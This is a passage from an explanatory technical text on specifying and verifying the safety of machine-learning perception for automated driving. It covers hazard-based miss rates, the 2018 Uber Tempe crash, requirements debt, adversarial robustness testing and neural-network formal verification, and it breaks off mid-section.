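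The final result is a crash probability of at most 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per frame. At ten frames a second, this would allow a crash every 126 hours. The figure is an upper limit under pessimistic assumptions, including a stopped car at every junction, and not a forecast. However, the assumption of independence is optimistic. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that it fails for unusual cars, because a detector that misses such a car once will probably keep missing it.

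*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) reuses the stopped-car scenario and counts a missed detection as hazardous only if the car is inside a defined region of interest. Engineers would have to draw this region carefully for pedestrians. A child about to run into the road starts on the pavement, so a region limited to the lane would exclude the frames where early detection matters most. Developers may also over-optimise whichever metric they choose.

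### Partial specifications and data requirements

Every metric so far depends on labels, and therefore on what the labellers counted as a pedestrian. Since nobody can define a pedestrian completely, Shahbeigi and Hawkins favour partial specifications, which state some properties that any correct output must have. For example, a pedestrian does not vanish between one frame and the next, and is still a pedestrian if the image gets slightly darker. Engineers can check both rules on unlabelled video. They can also describe a human body as a wireframe of joints, which is closer to how people recognise one than a list of pixels is.

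Such rules can guide training and testing. They can also be used in a runtime monitor, a separate function that checks the component during operation and triggers a fallback when its assumptions fail. It is hard to know when there are enough rules, and a plausible rule may be wrong. For example, a rule that pedestrians must touch the ground would reject a child on a parent's shoulders.

Because training examples stand in for the missing definition, engineers also need requirements for the data. The survey reports four criteria, which come from AMLAS, a method for arguing that learned components are safe. For the pedestrian detector they would mean roughly this:

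- **Relevance:** the images come from the kinds of street and camera in the ODD.
- **Completeness:** they cover the whole ODD, including rain, dusk and wheelchair users.
- **Accuracy:** the labels are correct, and the boxes fit the people.
- **Balance:** each important group or condition appears often enough, so that children, for instance, are not a handful among thousands of adults.

These words remain subjective without something to compare the data with. Shahbeigi and Hawkins found only one framework that addresses this, by listing a field's relevant concepts and their variations and checking how many of them appear in the dataset. A balanced test set with as many children as adults gives a good estimate of recall for children, but its overall recall no longer reflects recall on the street. Salay and colleagues avoid this by testing each condition separately and weighting the results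 by how often the condition occurs.

Robustness is harder to specify. The survey finds that the term still lacks a formal, universally accepted definition, and that researchers usually address one aspect of it, such as image noise or adversarial attacks, without considering the wider operating context. "The detector shall be robust" is therefore not a measurable requirement until engineers specify the disturbance, its size and the loss of performance they will accept. One proposal uses human vision as the standard, so that if a driver can still recognise an object after the image has changed, the component should too.

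### The missing requirement in Tempe

A missing requirement contributed to the March 2018 crash in Tempe, in which an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crossing. The car was driving itself at night with a human operator on board. In its November 2019 report, the US National Transportation Safety Board used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash.

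| Seconds before impact | How the system classified her | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not on the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle, then alternating with unknown object | Stationary, or travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | Bicycle | Stationary, then travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; planned to steer around her |
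| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; suppressed braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown |

The car's sensors first detected the pedestrian about 107 metres away. Even within Uber's braking limits, the car could have stopped in less than half that distance. A metric that counted detected objects would therefore have recorded a success. But the system never classified her as a pedestrian, and the NTSB found that its design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The software also discarded her earlier positions each time the classification changed, so it could not determine that she was walking towards the car's lane.

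Uber knew that people might cross the road away from crossings. Its test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, operators occasionally met such pedestrians, and their training covered the hazard. But Uber left the hazard to its operators and did not turn it into a requirement for the software. The one-second delay was a requirement meant to control a different hazard, violent braking after false alarms, and it made the hazard to pedestrians worse. Even after the second had passed, the system did not brake hard, because its design allowed emergency braking only if that would avoid the crash altogether.

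The missing requirement was one of several causes of the crash. The NTSB named the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, its poor oversight of operators and the pedestrian's impairment by drugs. Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency brake to avoid radar interference, and Volvo's simulations suggest that this brake might have prevented the crash or reduced its severity. After the crash, Uber changed the software to allow for people crossing anywhere and to keep an object's history when its classification changes. It also phased out the delay, allowed hard braking to make a crash less severe and left Volvo's brake switched on.

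### Requirements debt

Requirements can also go out of date. Saeeda and Abraham (2026), in *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, use "requirements debt" for the incomplete, inconsistent or outdated requirements that build up when a team changes a system faster than it updates and checks its documents. Between March and June 2025 they interviewed 13 practitioners and three researchers for about an hour each. They coded more than 800 transcript passages and grouped them into themes. They report 13 car-industry companies, but their list of interviewees includes only 11 because two appear twice.

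They describe several ways the debt arises. In "semantic drift", engineers retrain a model and its behaviour no longer matches the written requirement. A validation backlog builds up when software updates arrive faster than testers can check them. A new camera or lidar changes the range or resolution that other requirements assumed. Safety evidence also falls behind new versions of the standards. One interviewee said that crash-test programmes now differ between countries, so manufacturers have to maintain several versions of the same requirement. Another accepted that a new model may do worse in one area if it improves in a more important one. That trade-off is reasonable only if someone checks the loss against the hazard it affects.

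The study gives a plausible account of how requirements become outdated, but it did not measure how common the problem is or whether it has caused accidents. It draws mainly on the Swedish car industry. The interviewers asked about changing requirements, and Saeeda and Abraham developed the idea of debt from the answers. They recommend keeping a register of overdue checks and having engineers update the safety case (the structured argument that the system is acceptably safe) with each retraining.

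Linking each frame-level figure to a hazard makes such updates less work. In the method of Salay and colleagues, engineers who retrain the detector have to measure the frame-level miss rates again, and can then calculate the higher-level figures from them. A change to the tracker, the brakes or the frame rate takes more work, because it alters how many misses lead to a crash, so the engineers also have to repeat the physical analysis.

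## Specifying robustness and testing it by attack

The miss rates that engineers derive from a hazard apply to images like those in the test set. Engineers also need a robustness requirement for disturbed images, and they must make several choices before writing one.

### The choices in a robustness requirement

A detector that copes with camera noise may still fail in fog or against a hostile passer-by. The *MLEAP Final Report*, from a research project by Airbus Protect and two partners for EASA, divides disturbances to images into pixel, domain, object, scene and scenario levels. For the pedestrian detector, noise would be a pixel-level change and a carnival costume an object-level one. A child running out from behind a van would be a scenario-level change, which a single image cannot represent.

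If the disturbance is deliberate, engineers also need a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can alter. The attacker knows the network's parameters in a white-box attack, but can only submit inputs and observe the outputs in a black-box attack. Engineers usually have to assume more knowledge than a typical attacker has, because anyone can buy the car and remove its computer.

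The size of a disturbance can be measured as a physical quantity, such as millimetres of rain per hour, or as a change in pixel values. Rainfall is easy to relate to the ODD but hard to reproduce in a test, while pixel changes are easy to reproduce but weather records don't give their frequency.

Some changes in a detector's output do not matter. If rain lowers a pedestrian's score from 0.9 to 0.6 and the threshold is 0.5, the car still brakes. An unchanged output can also be wrong. A detector that never draws a box gives the same output for every image, so it is perfectly stable but misses every pedestrian.

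A hypothetical requirement that makes these choices might read: "In rain of up to 10 mm per hour, recall for pedestrians within 40 metres shall be at most two percentage points lower than in the same scenes when dry, with no increase in false alarms." A tester could check this, and engineers could use the result in the hazard analysis.

### The norm-ball definition

Most research on adversarial robustness uses a narrower definition, which suits a classifier that gives each image one label. Let *x* be an image, written as a list of numbers for the colours of its pixels, *y* its correct label and *f* the model. The model is robust at *x* if

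*f*(*x* + *δ*) = *y* for every *δ* with ‖*δ*‖ₚ ≤ *ε*

A model is robust at an image if it gives the correct label for that image and for every image that differs from it by no more than *ε*. The change *δ* is a list of numbers that the attacker adds to the pixel values, and the norm ‖*δ*‖ₚ measures its size. The images within the limit form a "ball" around the original. Robust accuracy is the share of test images at which the model is robust, so it considers the worst case within each ball but averages over the test images.

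Two norms are common. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. Digital images usually store colours in levels from 0 to 255, so a limit of 8/255 lets the attacker change every value by up to eight levels, about 3% of the range. The ℓ₂ norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. With values scaled from 0 to 1, an ℓ₂ limit of 0.5 lets the attacker change one value by half its range, or all 3,072 values of a 32 × 32 colour image by about two levels each.

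The definition is exact enough for mathematical proof, but it leaves out most of the image changes that occur on a street. Fog changes many pixels by far more than eight levels, and so does a slight shift of the camera that a person would hardly notice. A sticker completely changes a small number of pixels. The definition also applies only around the chosen test images, so it gives no assurance about streets unlike those in the images.

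A single value of *ε* for day and night is a poor requirement because it can be impossible to meet. Suppose *ε* is eight intensity levels, and a pedestrian in dark clothes at night differs from the background by fewer than eight at every pixel. The ball around that image then includes one where the pedestrian has vanished, and no detector could correctly find them there.

### EASA's objectives for stability, robustness and security

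EASA splits the subject according to what varies and how severe the variation is. Three of its learning-management (LM) objectives concern stability and robustness.

| Objective | What varies | Example for the pedestrian detector |
|---|---|---|
| LM-11: stability of the learning algorithm | Training data, labels, random starting values and training settings | Recall for children stays similar when engineers train the network again |
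| LM-12: stability of the trained model | Ordinary fluctuations in the input, over the whole ODD | Camera noise does not make a box flicker on and off |
| LM-13: robustness of the trained model | Adverse conditions, including rare cases in the ODD, OOD inputs and adversarial inputs | The detector still works in fog, or when someone wears a pattern computed to defeat it |

LM-11 is the easiest of the three to overlook because it concerns the training process rather than the finished model. Five training runs that differ only in their random starting values might give recall for children of between 79% and 91%. If a manufacturer ships the best run, its higher recall may be due to luck, and the next retraining could lose the improvement.

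The applicant has to set acceptable levels for stability and robustness before training, and the disturbances used for stability should be representative of the ODD. EASA gives no figures for these levels. Two further objectives, IMP-09 and IMP-10, require the applicant to repeat the checks on the model in the form that will run on the aircraft, since converting a network for a smaller computer can change its behaviour. The examples under IMP-10 include fog and OOD inputs but not adversarial ones. An applicant would be unwise to skip adversarial inputs, because any attack will be on the converted model.

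The MLEAP consortium notes that ISO and IEC standards tend to use "robustness" to cover both stability and robustness. A supplier could therefore claim robustness after testing only with mild noise, so a buyer should ask which disturbances the supplier applied. The consortium also found that engineers can mostly verify these properties only locally, around particular inputs. It considers statistical testing suitable for checking the stability of both the training process and the model, but found that field trials give only limited confidence.

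EASA's information-security (IS) objectives apply to attackers. Under IS-01, the applicant identifies security risks that could affect safety, including those specific to machine learning. Under IS-02 it documents how it will reduce them, and under IS-03 it verifies that the measures work. EASA names three kinds of attack to consider:

- **Evasion:** the attacker makes small changes to an input that cause a large change in the output.
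- **Poisoning:** the attacker alters the training data so that the model learns a behaviour the attacker wants.
- **Oracle:** the attacker submits carefully chosen inputs and studies the outputs, often to prepare one of the other attacks or to copy the model.

For evasion, EASA refers applicants to the adversarial tests under LM-13, so the same tests can support both the robustness and the security case. The AI Act, by contrast, puts accidents and attacks in separate paragraphs. EASA also concedes that no recognised protection works in all cases, and it expects protection to degrade faster for learned components than for ordinary aviation technology. It therefore wants systems to fail safely and securely when someone invents a new attack. A car with a backup radar might do this.

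These objectives come from Issue 02 of EASA's guidance, dated March 2024. EASA opened the proposed Issue 03, dated 3 June 2026 (EASA, 2026), to ten weeks of comment, so applicants should check the final wording.

### Human vision as the standard

Neither the norm ball nor EASA's guidance specifies how much fog or frost a detector should tolerate. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) takes human vision as the standard and sets thresholds by experiment.

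They began with a checklist of 1,470 things that can go wrong in computer vision and kept the 954 that a change to a single image could represent. The eight image changes they chose to test were frost, brightness, contrast, defocus blur, Gaussian noise, JPEG compression and two kinds of colour change, and did not include fog or glare.

To compare such different changes, Hu and colleagues needed a common scale. They used VIF, an existing measure of how much visual information an altered image keeps, and defined the visual change as

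Δᵥ = 1 − VIF

Δᵥ is zero if the change is invisible or improves the image. A value near 1 means little of the original information is left.

Hu and colleagues showed images to about 2,000 people recruited online, for a fifth of a second each, and asked whether they contained a car. Each of the eight changes was tested with 1,000 pairs of original and altered images. Five people judged each image, and nobody saw two versions of the same picture. The researchers sorted the pairs by the amount of visual change and used a statistical test to find the point at which people did significantly worse than on the originals, which for frost was a visual change of 0.84.

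The first requirement, correctness preservation, is that for frost up to 0.84, the model's accuracy must be at least as high as on the original images. The second, prediction preservation, is that for frost up to 0.91, the model must keep its original answer as often as it does when the change is barely visible. Checking the second requirement does not require correct labels.

None of the 13 image classifiers that Hu and colleagues tested met the requirements with 95% confidence, though some missed by very little. Noise reduced the accuracy of ResNet50, a widely used network, from 99.5% to 99.1%. A network tested on smaller images fell further, from 99.4% to 91.3%, when the contrast changed. Testing consistency as well as accuracy was useful because the network that came second of seven for accuracy on compressed images came last for consistency, meaning that it changed its answers more than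 the others did.

This approach gives an assessor a reason for the threshold, which a limit of 8/255 does not. It is also quick, since the judgements for each kind of change took about 1,000 seconds of viewing time in total. But the threshold is valid only for similar images. For frost on a set of low-resolution images, it fell from 0.84 to 0.61, so a manufacturer would have to repeat the experiment with pictures from its own camera. The threshold also depends on the time limit for viewing. People who could look for a full second would probably tolerate more frost, which would make the requirement stricter.

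The requirement has gaps. It compares a model with its own performance on clear images, so a poor model can pass. In an illustration by Hu and colleagues, ResNet50 recognises only one in three original images and one in three brightened ones, yet satisfies correctness preservation. Engineers would need to add a minimum recall. The requirement also averages over the whole range, so good results in light frost can offset failures near the limit. Human vision is also a doubtful ceiling for safety. Drivers need an automatic brake when they cannot see a pedestrian in thick fog, but a requirement based on human vision would not cover those conditions.

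### Testing by attack

Hu and colleagues choose the strength of each change at random. An attacker looks for the worst change instead, and a tester can do the same. The usual search starts from a test image and calculates how a slight change in each pixel value would affect the network's error. It moves every value a little in the direction that increases the error, cuts back any change that exceeds the limit, and repeats. If the network gives a wrong answer at any step, the attack has succeeded.

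A successful attack proves that the model is not robust at that image, but a failed attack does not prove robustness, because a better search might have succeeded. If an attack defeats a model on 340 of 1,000 test images, the model's robust accuracy on that test set is at most 66%, and it may be far lower. Attacks can therefore give only an upper bound on robustness, whereas formal verification can give a lower bound.

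The difference matters in practice because researchers have often taken the failure of a weak attack as evidence of a strong defence. Some defences round off the input or add random steps, which prevents an attacker from usefully calculating the best direction in which to change the input but leaves the errors that calculation would have found. In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine learning conference and found that seven relied on such effects. They replaced the obstructed calculation with an approximation and broke six of the seven completely and the other partially.

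*Auto-ART* (2026) describes an automated testing tool that checks for this kind of concealment. The check detected 11 of 12 setups known to have the problem, but with so few cases the true detection rate could be as low as 64%. An assessor who sees a high score under attack should ask whether the testers designed an attack specifically for that defence.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, runs the same test on every model so that results can be compared. *VanillaBench* (2026) describes that test, AutoAttack, as a combination of four attacks that needs no tuning. In July 2026 the leaderboard listed 98 models for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, at the 8/255 limit. The newest was from 2024, so the standings may not reflect later progress.

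*Auto-ART*'s March 2026 copy of the leaderboard lists one model with 88.74% accuracy on unaltered images and 66.10% under attack, and another with 93.69% and 63.89%. The best entries exceed 70% under attack. AutoAttack makes the first model misclassify about 23 more images in every 100 by changing colours by at most eight levels. These models were trained to resist such attacks, and that training tends to reduce accuracy on unaltered images.

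A requirement for robust accuracy of 99% at this limit would therefore exclude every model on the leaderboard, even for a task much simpler than finding pedestrians. A good score also does not carry over to other kinds of change. *Auto-ART* reports an average worst-case gap between norms of 23.5 percentage points across ten models. *RobustBlack* (2024), a study of black-box attacks, describes the leaderboard as ranking defences within specific limits on the size of the change. Engineers can use the leaderboard to choose a training method, but not as evidence that their own detector is safe.

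### Attacks in the physical world

An attacker beside a road can put a sticker on a sign or wear a printed pattern, but normally cannot edit the image inside a car's computer. The sticker or pattern has to work from different distances and angles and in changing light. Researchers have shown that such attacks are possible, mostly against the kind of models universities use.

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) reports the first large-scale test of such attacks on commercial sign-recognition systems. The attacks, taken from earlier academic work, aimed to hide a real sign or make the system detect one that wasn't there. Some succeeded every time against certain functions of certain systems, but the attacks did not transfer well to others, and the overall success rate was much lower than earlier work had suggested.

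One likely reason is that commercial systems commonly store the locations of signs they detect. Suppose a sign is in view for 30 frames and an attack has an independent 90% chance of hiding it in each one. If a single detection is enough for the system to store the sign, the attack must succeed in all 30 frames, which has a probability of only about 4%. Storing detections also makes it easier to plant a false sign, because an attack with a 10% chance of success in each frame has a 96% chance of succeeding at least once. Correlated errors would make both figures less extreme, but the success rate per frame is still a poor measure of danger to the car.

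Memory probably helps less with pedestrians because they move. In 2020, Kaidi Xu and colleagues printed a T-shirt with a pattern computed to allow for wrinkles in the cloth. YOLOv2, a detector from 2016, failed to find the wearer in 57% of the frames they filmed. Even if errors in successive frames were independent, the T-shirt would hide its wearer for ten frames in a row about once in 280 encounters, whereas the earlier invented budget allows one such failure in 10,000. The result shows that a pattern can be dangerous without working in every frame, although it does not apply directly to a modern car with a newer detector and a radar.

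### Do tiny changes matter for safety?

Hu and colleagues object that earlier work mostly tested robustness to changes that people can barely see, while cars must handle a much wider range. An attacker who can alter every pixel by eight levels must already have access to the camera's data, and could delete the pedestrian from the image or switch off the brake. Random camera noise is also very unlikely to match the worst pattern that a deliberate search finds. Engineers therefore cannot infer from a low robust accuracy how often the detector will fail in fog, in glare or on an ordinary evening.

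Testing tiny input changes is still useful because each successful attack is a case where the smoothness assumption behind learned components fails. The tests are also precise and repeatable, so engineers can run them after every retraining and investigate if the result suddenly worsens.

A failure rate does not capture how attacks in general differ from weather. Fog affects only the cars in it, and engineers can estimate how often that will happen. A printed pattern that defeats one car may defeat every car with the same software, and anyone can copy it. How often it is used depends on people's intentions, which engineers cannot predict from past driving data. This is a much stronger argument for testing with patterned clothing and stickers than with invisible changes, because the visible attacks are the ones a stranger on the pavement can carry out.

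Hu and colleagues are right to prioritise natural disturbances such as fog and glare over attacks. They give no accident counts comparing the two, but a car will certainly meet bad weather, and most cars may never meet an attacker. For the braking system, engineers should first set limits for rain, fog, glare and darkness, which they can weight by how often each occurs in the operational design domain. They should treat physical attacks as a security risk with its own tests and fallback. The 8/255 test is still useful as a diagnostic, but it should not be a manufacturer's main evidence of robustness, because it covers the disturbance its cars are least likely to encounter.

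## Proving robustness by formal verification

When an attack fails, a stronger one might still succeed. A verifier is a program that analyses every input in a stated set at once to try to determine whether any attack within that set can succeed. If it finds a proof of robustness, no such attack exists.

Engineers give the verifier a trained network, a set of inputs and a condition on the outputs. For an image classifier, the set might contain every image within 8/255 of a test image, and the condition might be that the correct label keeps the highest score. The verifier works through the network layer by layer and calculates lower and upper bounds on each value. If the output bounds satisfy the condition, the verifier has proved it. If they are too loose, it splits the set into cases and calculates tighter bounds for each. The search ends with a proof, a counterexample (an input in the set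 that violates the condition) or a timeout, which leaves it unknown whether the condition holds.

A verifier is sound if it never proves a false property, and complete if it would prove or disprove every property given unlimited time. Soundness matters more for safety because a false proof may convince engineers that a dangerous network is safe, while a timeout only leaves them without an answer.

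### A network small enough to verify by hand

This network has two inputs and one output:

*y* = ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂) − ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) + 1.5

ReLU, a common building block of neural networks, leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. At the point (1, 0), both ReLUs give 1, so *y* is 1.5. The property to prove is that *y* stays positive when each input varies by up to 0.6, so *x*₁ ranges from 0.4 to 1.6 and *x*₂ from −0.6 to 0.6.

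The simplest method, interval bounds, tracks the lowest and highest possible value at each step. Both *x*₁ + *x*₂ and *x*₁ − *x*₂ lie between −0.2 and 2.2, so each ReLU outputs a value between 0 and 2.2. The lower bound on the network's output is therefore 0 − 2.2 + 1.5 = −0.7. This proves nothing, because no input produces −0.7. The second ReLU reaches 2.2 only at (1.6, −0.6), where the first gives 1, not 0. Interval bounds don't capture that both ReLUs depend on the same two inputs.

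Splitting on the signs recovers it. Once the sign inside each ReLU is fixed, the network becomes a simple linear formula:

| *x*₁ + *x*₂ | *x*₁ − *x*₂ | Formula for *y* | Lowest *y* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 2*x*₂ + 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Positive | Negative | *x*₁ + *x*₂ + 1.5 | 2.3 |
| Negative | Positive | 1.5 − *x*₁ + *x*₂ | 0.3 |
| Negative | Negative | Impossible, because *x*₁ would be negative | – |

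In the third case, *x*₁ + *x*₂ can be negative only if *x*₁ is below 0.6, so *y* cannot fall below 1.5 − 0.6 − 0.6 = 0.3. The output is therefore at least 0.3 everywhere in the set, and the property holds.

If each input may vary by 0.8, the property fails. The input (1, −0.8) is a counterexample, since its output is 0.2 − 1.8 + 1.5 = −0.1. For a variation of *r*, the lowest output is 1.5 − 2*r*, so the network is robust for every *r* below 0.75. Interval bounds alone can prove robustness only up to 0.375, half the true limit.

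### Exact methods

Each ReLU has two cases, so *n* ReLUs give up to 2ⁿ combinations. For a network with 300 ReLUs, that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far too many to check one at a time. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced an algorithm that avoids checking most of them. It extends the simplex method, a standard way of finding numbers that satisfy a list of linear inequalities. The algorithm represents each ReLU's input and output as separate variables, whose values may at first violate the ReLU's definition. It then corrects these violations one at a time, and splits a ReLU into its two cases only when necessary. In the paper's experiments, the algorithm could ignore or discard many of the ReLUs, which made the search space at least ten times smaller.

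Katz and colleagues also proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A method that was fast for every network would therefore also solve many other hard problems quickly, including many scheduling puzzles, and nobody has found such a method or expects to. Logic puzzles, for example, can be turned into networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 test networks built this way. Each can produce a certain output only if its puzzle has a solution, so a verifier that handled all such networks quickly would also solve all such puzzles quickly.

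NP-completeness concerns the worst case, so a verifier can still be fast on useful networks, but engineers cannot be sure in advance of getting an answer.

Mixed-integer programming is another exact method. It gives each ReLU a switch *s* that must be 0 or 1. If *a* is the value entering the ReLU, *z* the value leaving it, and *l* and *u* the lower and upper limits on *a*, with *l* negative and *u* positive, the constraints are

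*z* ≥ 0, *z* ≥ *a*, *z* ≤ *u* · *s*, *z* ≤ *a* − *l* · (1 − *s*)

Constraints can represent a ReLU with input *a* and output *z* by using a switch *s* that is either 0 or 1. They force *z* to equal *a* when *s* is 1 and to equal zero when *s* is 0. Engineers can pass these constraints to general-purpose optimisation software that companies also use for planning and logistics. Tight bounds on *a* help a lot, because a ReLU whose input can't change sign needs no switch.

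### Bound propagation with branch and bound

Alpha-beta-CROWN, the verifier that won the competition in both 2025 and 2026, combines quickly computed bounds with splitting. It encloses each ReLU between two straight lines instead of two fixed numbers, and carries the resulting linear formulas back to the inputs. This preserves much of the information that interval bounds lose.

In the network above, the lowest *y* depends on how small the first ReLU can be and how large the second can be. The verifier bounds the second from above with the line that rises from 0 at −0.2 to 2.2 at 2.2, which the ReLU never exceeds in that range. It can bound the first from below with any line through zero whose slope α is between 0 and 1, since the ReLU never falls below such a line. With α = 0 the lower bound on *y* is −0.7, no better than before. With α = 1 it is 0.2, and with the best choice, 11/12, it is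 about 0.22. A well-chosen slope therefore proves the property without splitting. The verifier searches for good slopes by repeated small improvements, much as training adjusts a network's parameters.

If the best lines are still too loose, the verifier branches. It picks a ReLU, treats the positive and negative cases separately, calculates a bound for each and drops every case it has proved. The "beta" in the name is a weight that lets the bound use the condition defining a case. In the third row of the table, the formula 1.5 − *x*₁ + *x*₂ can fall to −0.7 over the whole set. In that case *x*₁ + *x*₂ is negative, so adding β(*x*₁ + *x*₂) can only lower the result. With β = 1 the formula becomes 1.5 + 2*x*₂, which is at least 0.3.

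These steps suit graphics processors, which can bound many cases in parallel. Ladner and colleagues also report on SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that runs an attack, tries to prove the property with optimised linear bounds and never splits the problem into cases. It settled 46% of the 2026 questions, compared with 94% for alpha-beta-CROWN.

### The ACAS Xu networks

The best-known test case for these methods is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that advises a turn when another aircraft comes too close. Its developers had stored the advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was more than certified aircraft computers could easily hold. They explored replacing it with 45 small neural networks that together needed less than 3 megabytes. The networks were harder to verify, because a regulator could in principle inspect every entry in the table but not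 every possible input to a network.

Each network has 300 ReLUs and about 13,000 parameters. It takes five numbers describing the relative position, courses and speeds of the two aircraft, and scores five possible pieces of advice. The system chooses the one with the lowest score. Katz and colleagues proved, for an early prototype, several properties of this advice. For example, it is always "clear of conflict" if the intruder is far enough away, and never "clear of conflict" if the intruder is close and on a collision course.

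Researchers still use ten of these properties as a benchmark. Four apply to all 45 networks and six to a single network each, which makes 186 verification problems. In the original work, checking a property took between seconds and days, and some runs never finished. In the 2026 competition, three tools solved all 186 problems within a limit of 116 seconds each, and many of alpha-beta-CROWN's proofs took about two seconds. The tools proved that the property holds in 139 cases and found a counterexample, an input for which the network violates the property, in the other 47, about a quarter of the total.

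ACAS Xu suits verification unusually well because its five inputs have a physical meaning. An engineer can write "the intruder is at least this far away" directly as a set of inputs, and a proof covers every situation in that set. Nobody can describe "a pedestrian is 20 metres ahead" as limits on pixel values. However, the proofs cover only one piece of advice at a time. Showing that a whole sequence of advice keeps two aircraft apart requires a separate analysis of how the aircraft move.

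### What verifiers can handle

VNN-COMP has compared verifiers every year since 2020, on hardware of equal cost. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. The results of alpha-beta-CROWN in July 2026 give an idea of what the best tools can do:

| Task | Parameters per network | Change to the input | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to aircraft (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | Anything in the stated situation | 186 of 186 |
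| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | Sensor readings altered by up to 40% | 62 of 62 |
| Indoor objects | 466,000 to 7.4 million | Camera moved by, for example, 0.01 mm | 99 of 100 |
| Photographs in 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Small changes to all pixels | 160 of 200 |
| Photographs, small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Up to one colour level per value | 123 of 200 |
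| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 1 to 15 colour levels per value | 36 of 45 |
| Photographs, VGG-16 | 138 million | From one pixel to all pixels | 18 of 18 |

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The tool settled every question about the largest network, though some of these allowed only one pixel to change. It failed to settle 77 questions about vision transformers less than a thousandth of that size. Transformers contain more complicated functions than ReLUs. For ReLU networks, the difficulty depends largely on how many ReLUs could receive either a positive or a negative value across the set of inputs being checked.

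The "settled" column also counts both proofs of robustness and counterexamples. All 36 answers for traffic signs were counterexamples, so no tool proved any network robust around any sign. Two of these three networks recognise more than 95% of unaltered German signs.

Alpha-beta-CROWN settled 3,164 of 3,373 questions in the main track in 2026. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that it settled 2,575 of 2,699 in 2025. The share fell slightly, from 95% to 94%, but the competing teams had voted harder tasks into the main track, so the fall does not mean the tool got worse. Both percentages are inflated. Almost a third of the 2026 questions concern one kind of tiny network, with about 4,000 parameters, that classifies sentences, and without those the share drops to 91%. The shares also don't predict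 success on a new network, since the people who proposed the tasks often removed the easy cases.

One task resembles pedestrian detection. It uses a cut-down version of YOLOv2, the detector that the printed T-shirt fooled, and requires proof that at least one box still finds the object after any small change to the image. The tool proved 66 of 72 cases. But the images measure 52 by 52 pixels, and a full high-definition camera image has more than 750 times as many pixels, so a maker of an emergency brake could not expect the same success with its real detector.

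The table also shows how small the verified disturbances are. A camera on a moving car shifts by much more than a hundredth of a millimetre. Some researchers address this by attaching a generator network, which turns a few numbers into an image, and verifying the two networks together. In one competition task, the generator draws a vehicle at a chosen distance, and the verifier checks whether the estimated distance stays close to the chosen one. The input set then has five dimensions instead of thousands, and it varies something an engineer cares about. However, the proof covers only images the generator can draw, so if the generator draws fog poorly, the proof has little bearing on driving in real fog.

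### Wrong answers and rounding errors

Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition gave wrong answers, 1,135 in total. Agate, an unfinished newcomer, gave 955 of them because a last-minute bug spoiled its counterexamples. The winner gave one wrong answer, on a task designed to catch unsound verifiers by hiding counterexamples where attacks rarely find them.

An invalid counterexample does little harm because anyone can detect it by running the network on it. False proofs are harder to catch. The organisers usually don't know the right answer, so they count a proof as wrong only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. The competition may therefore undercount false proofs. The same doubt applies to one of the best results in 2026, when a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer questions, compared with the winner's 123. The task's creators had removed the images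 on which their attacks succeeded, so it offers few chances to expose a false proof.

The results of the 2025 competition depended on what counted as a valid counterexample. The organisers found that rounding could make the same counterexample produce different outputs on different hardware, so they scored the tools twice. The tools gave 62 wrong answers in the main track with no tolerance, and 495 when the organisers also accepted counterexamples that missed by up to a millionth. Under the looser rule, the tool NNV fell from first place to last on the task with 100 classes of photographs, because 19 of its 190 proofs counted as false. Kaulen and colleagues report no wrong answers from alpha-beta-CROWN under either rule.

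The 2026 rules compromise by requiring the input to lie exactly within the stated set but allowing the output to miss by up to one ten-thousandth. A tool still earns points for such a near miss, but the organisers don't use it to mark another tool's proof as wrong.

The problem arises because computers store most numbers with limited precision. In common 32-bit arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 gives 100,000,000, because the format has no room for the last digit. Subtracting 100,000,000 afterwards leaves 0, but doing the subtraction first leaves 1. Networks add up thousands of numbers, and different processors may add them in different orders. Most verifiers, however, treat arithmetic as exact. In the hand-worked example, rounding makes no difference at a variation of 0.6, because the lowest output is 0.3 and rounding errors are around a ten-millionth. At 0.75 the lowest output is exactly zero,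 so rounding could make it positive or negative.

Attackers can exploit numerical errors. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) cites work from 2020 in which Kai Jia and Martin Rinard used such errors to refute robustness claims. It also describes a more ordinary danger, that engineers verify one version of a network and install another. The network usually passes from the training software through an exchange format to the verifier, and each conversion can change it slightly. If two programs treat the edges of an image differently, for example, the proof applies to a different network from the one installed. For a safety engineer, this mismatch is probably the greater risk, because it can affect every input and not just those near a boundary.

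Requiring the verifier to prove that *y* is at least 0.01, not just positive, is a sensible precaution against rounding errors. This margin does not protect against a bug in the verifier or a faulty conversion.

### Machine-checked proofs and AI-written verifiers

A verifier may have bugs, so it can also output a certificate, a record that a much simpler program can use to check the result. In the hand-worked example, the certificate could be the number α = 11/12. Finding the best slope takes a search, but checking that it gives a positive bound takes a few lines of arithmetic.

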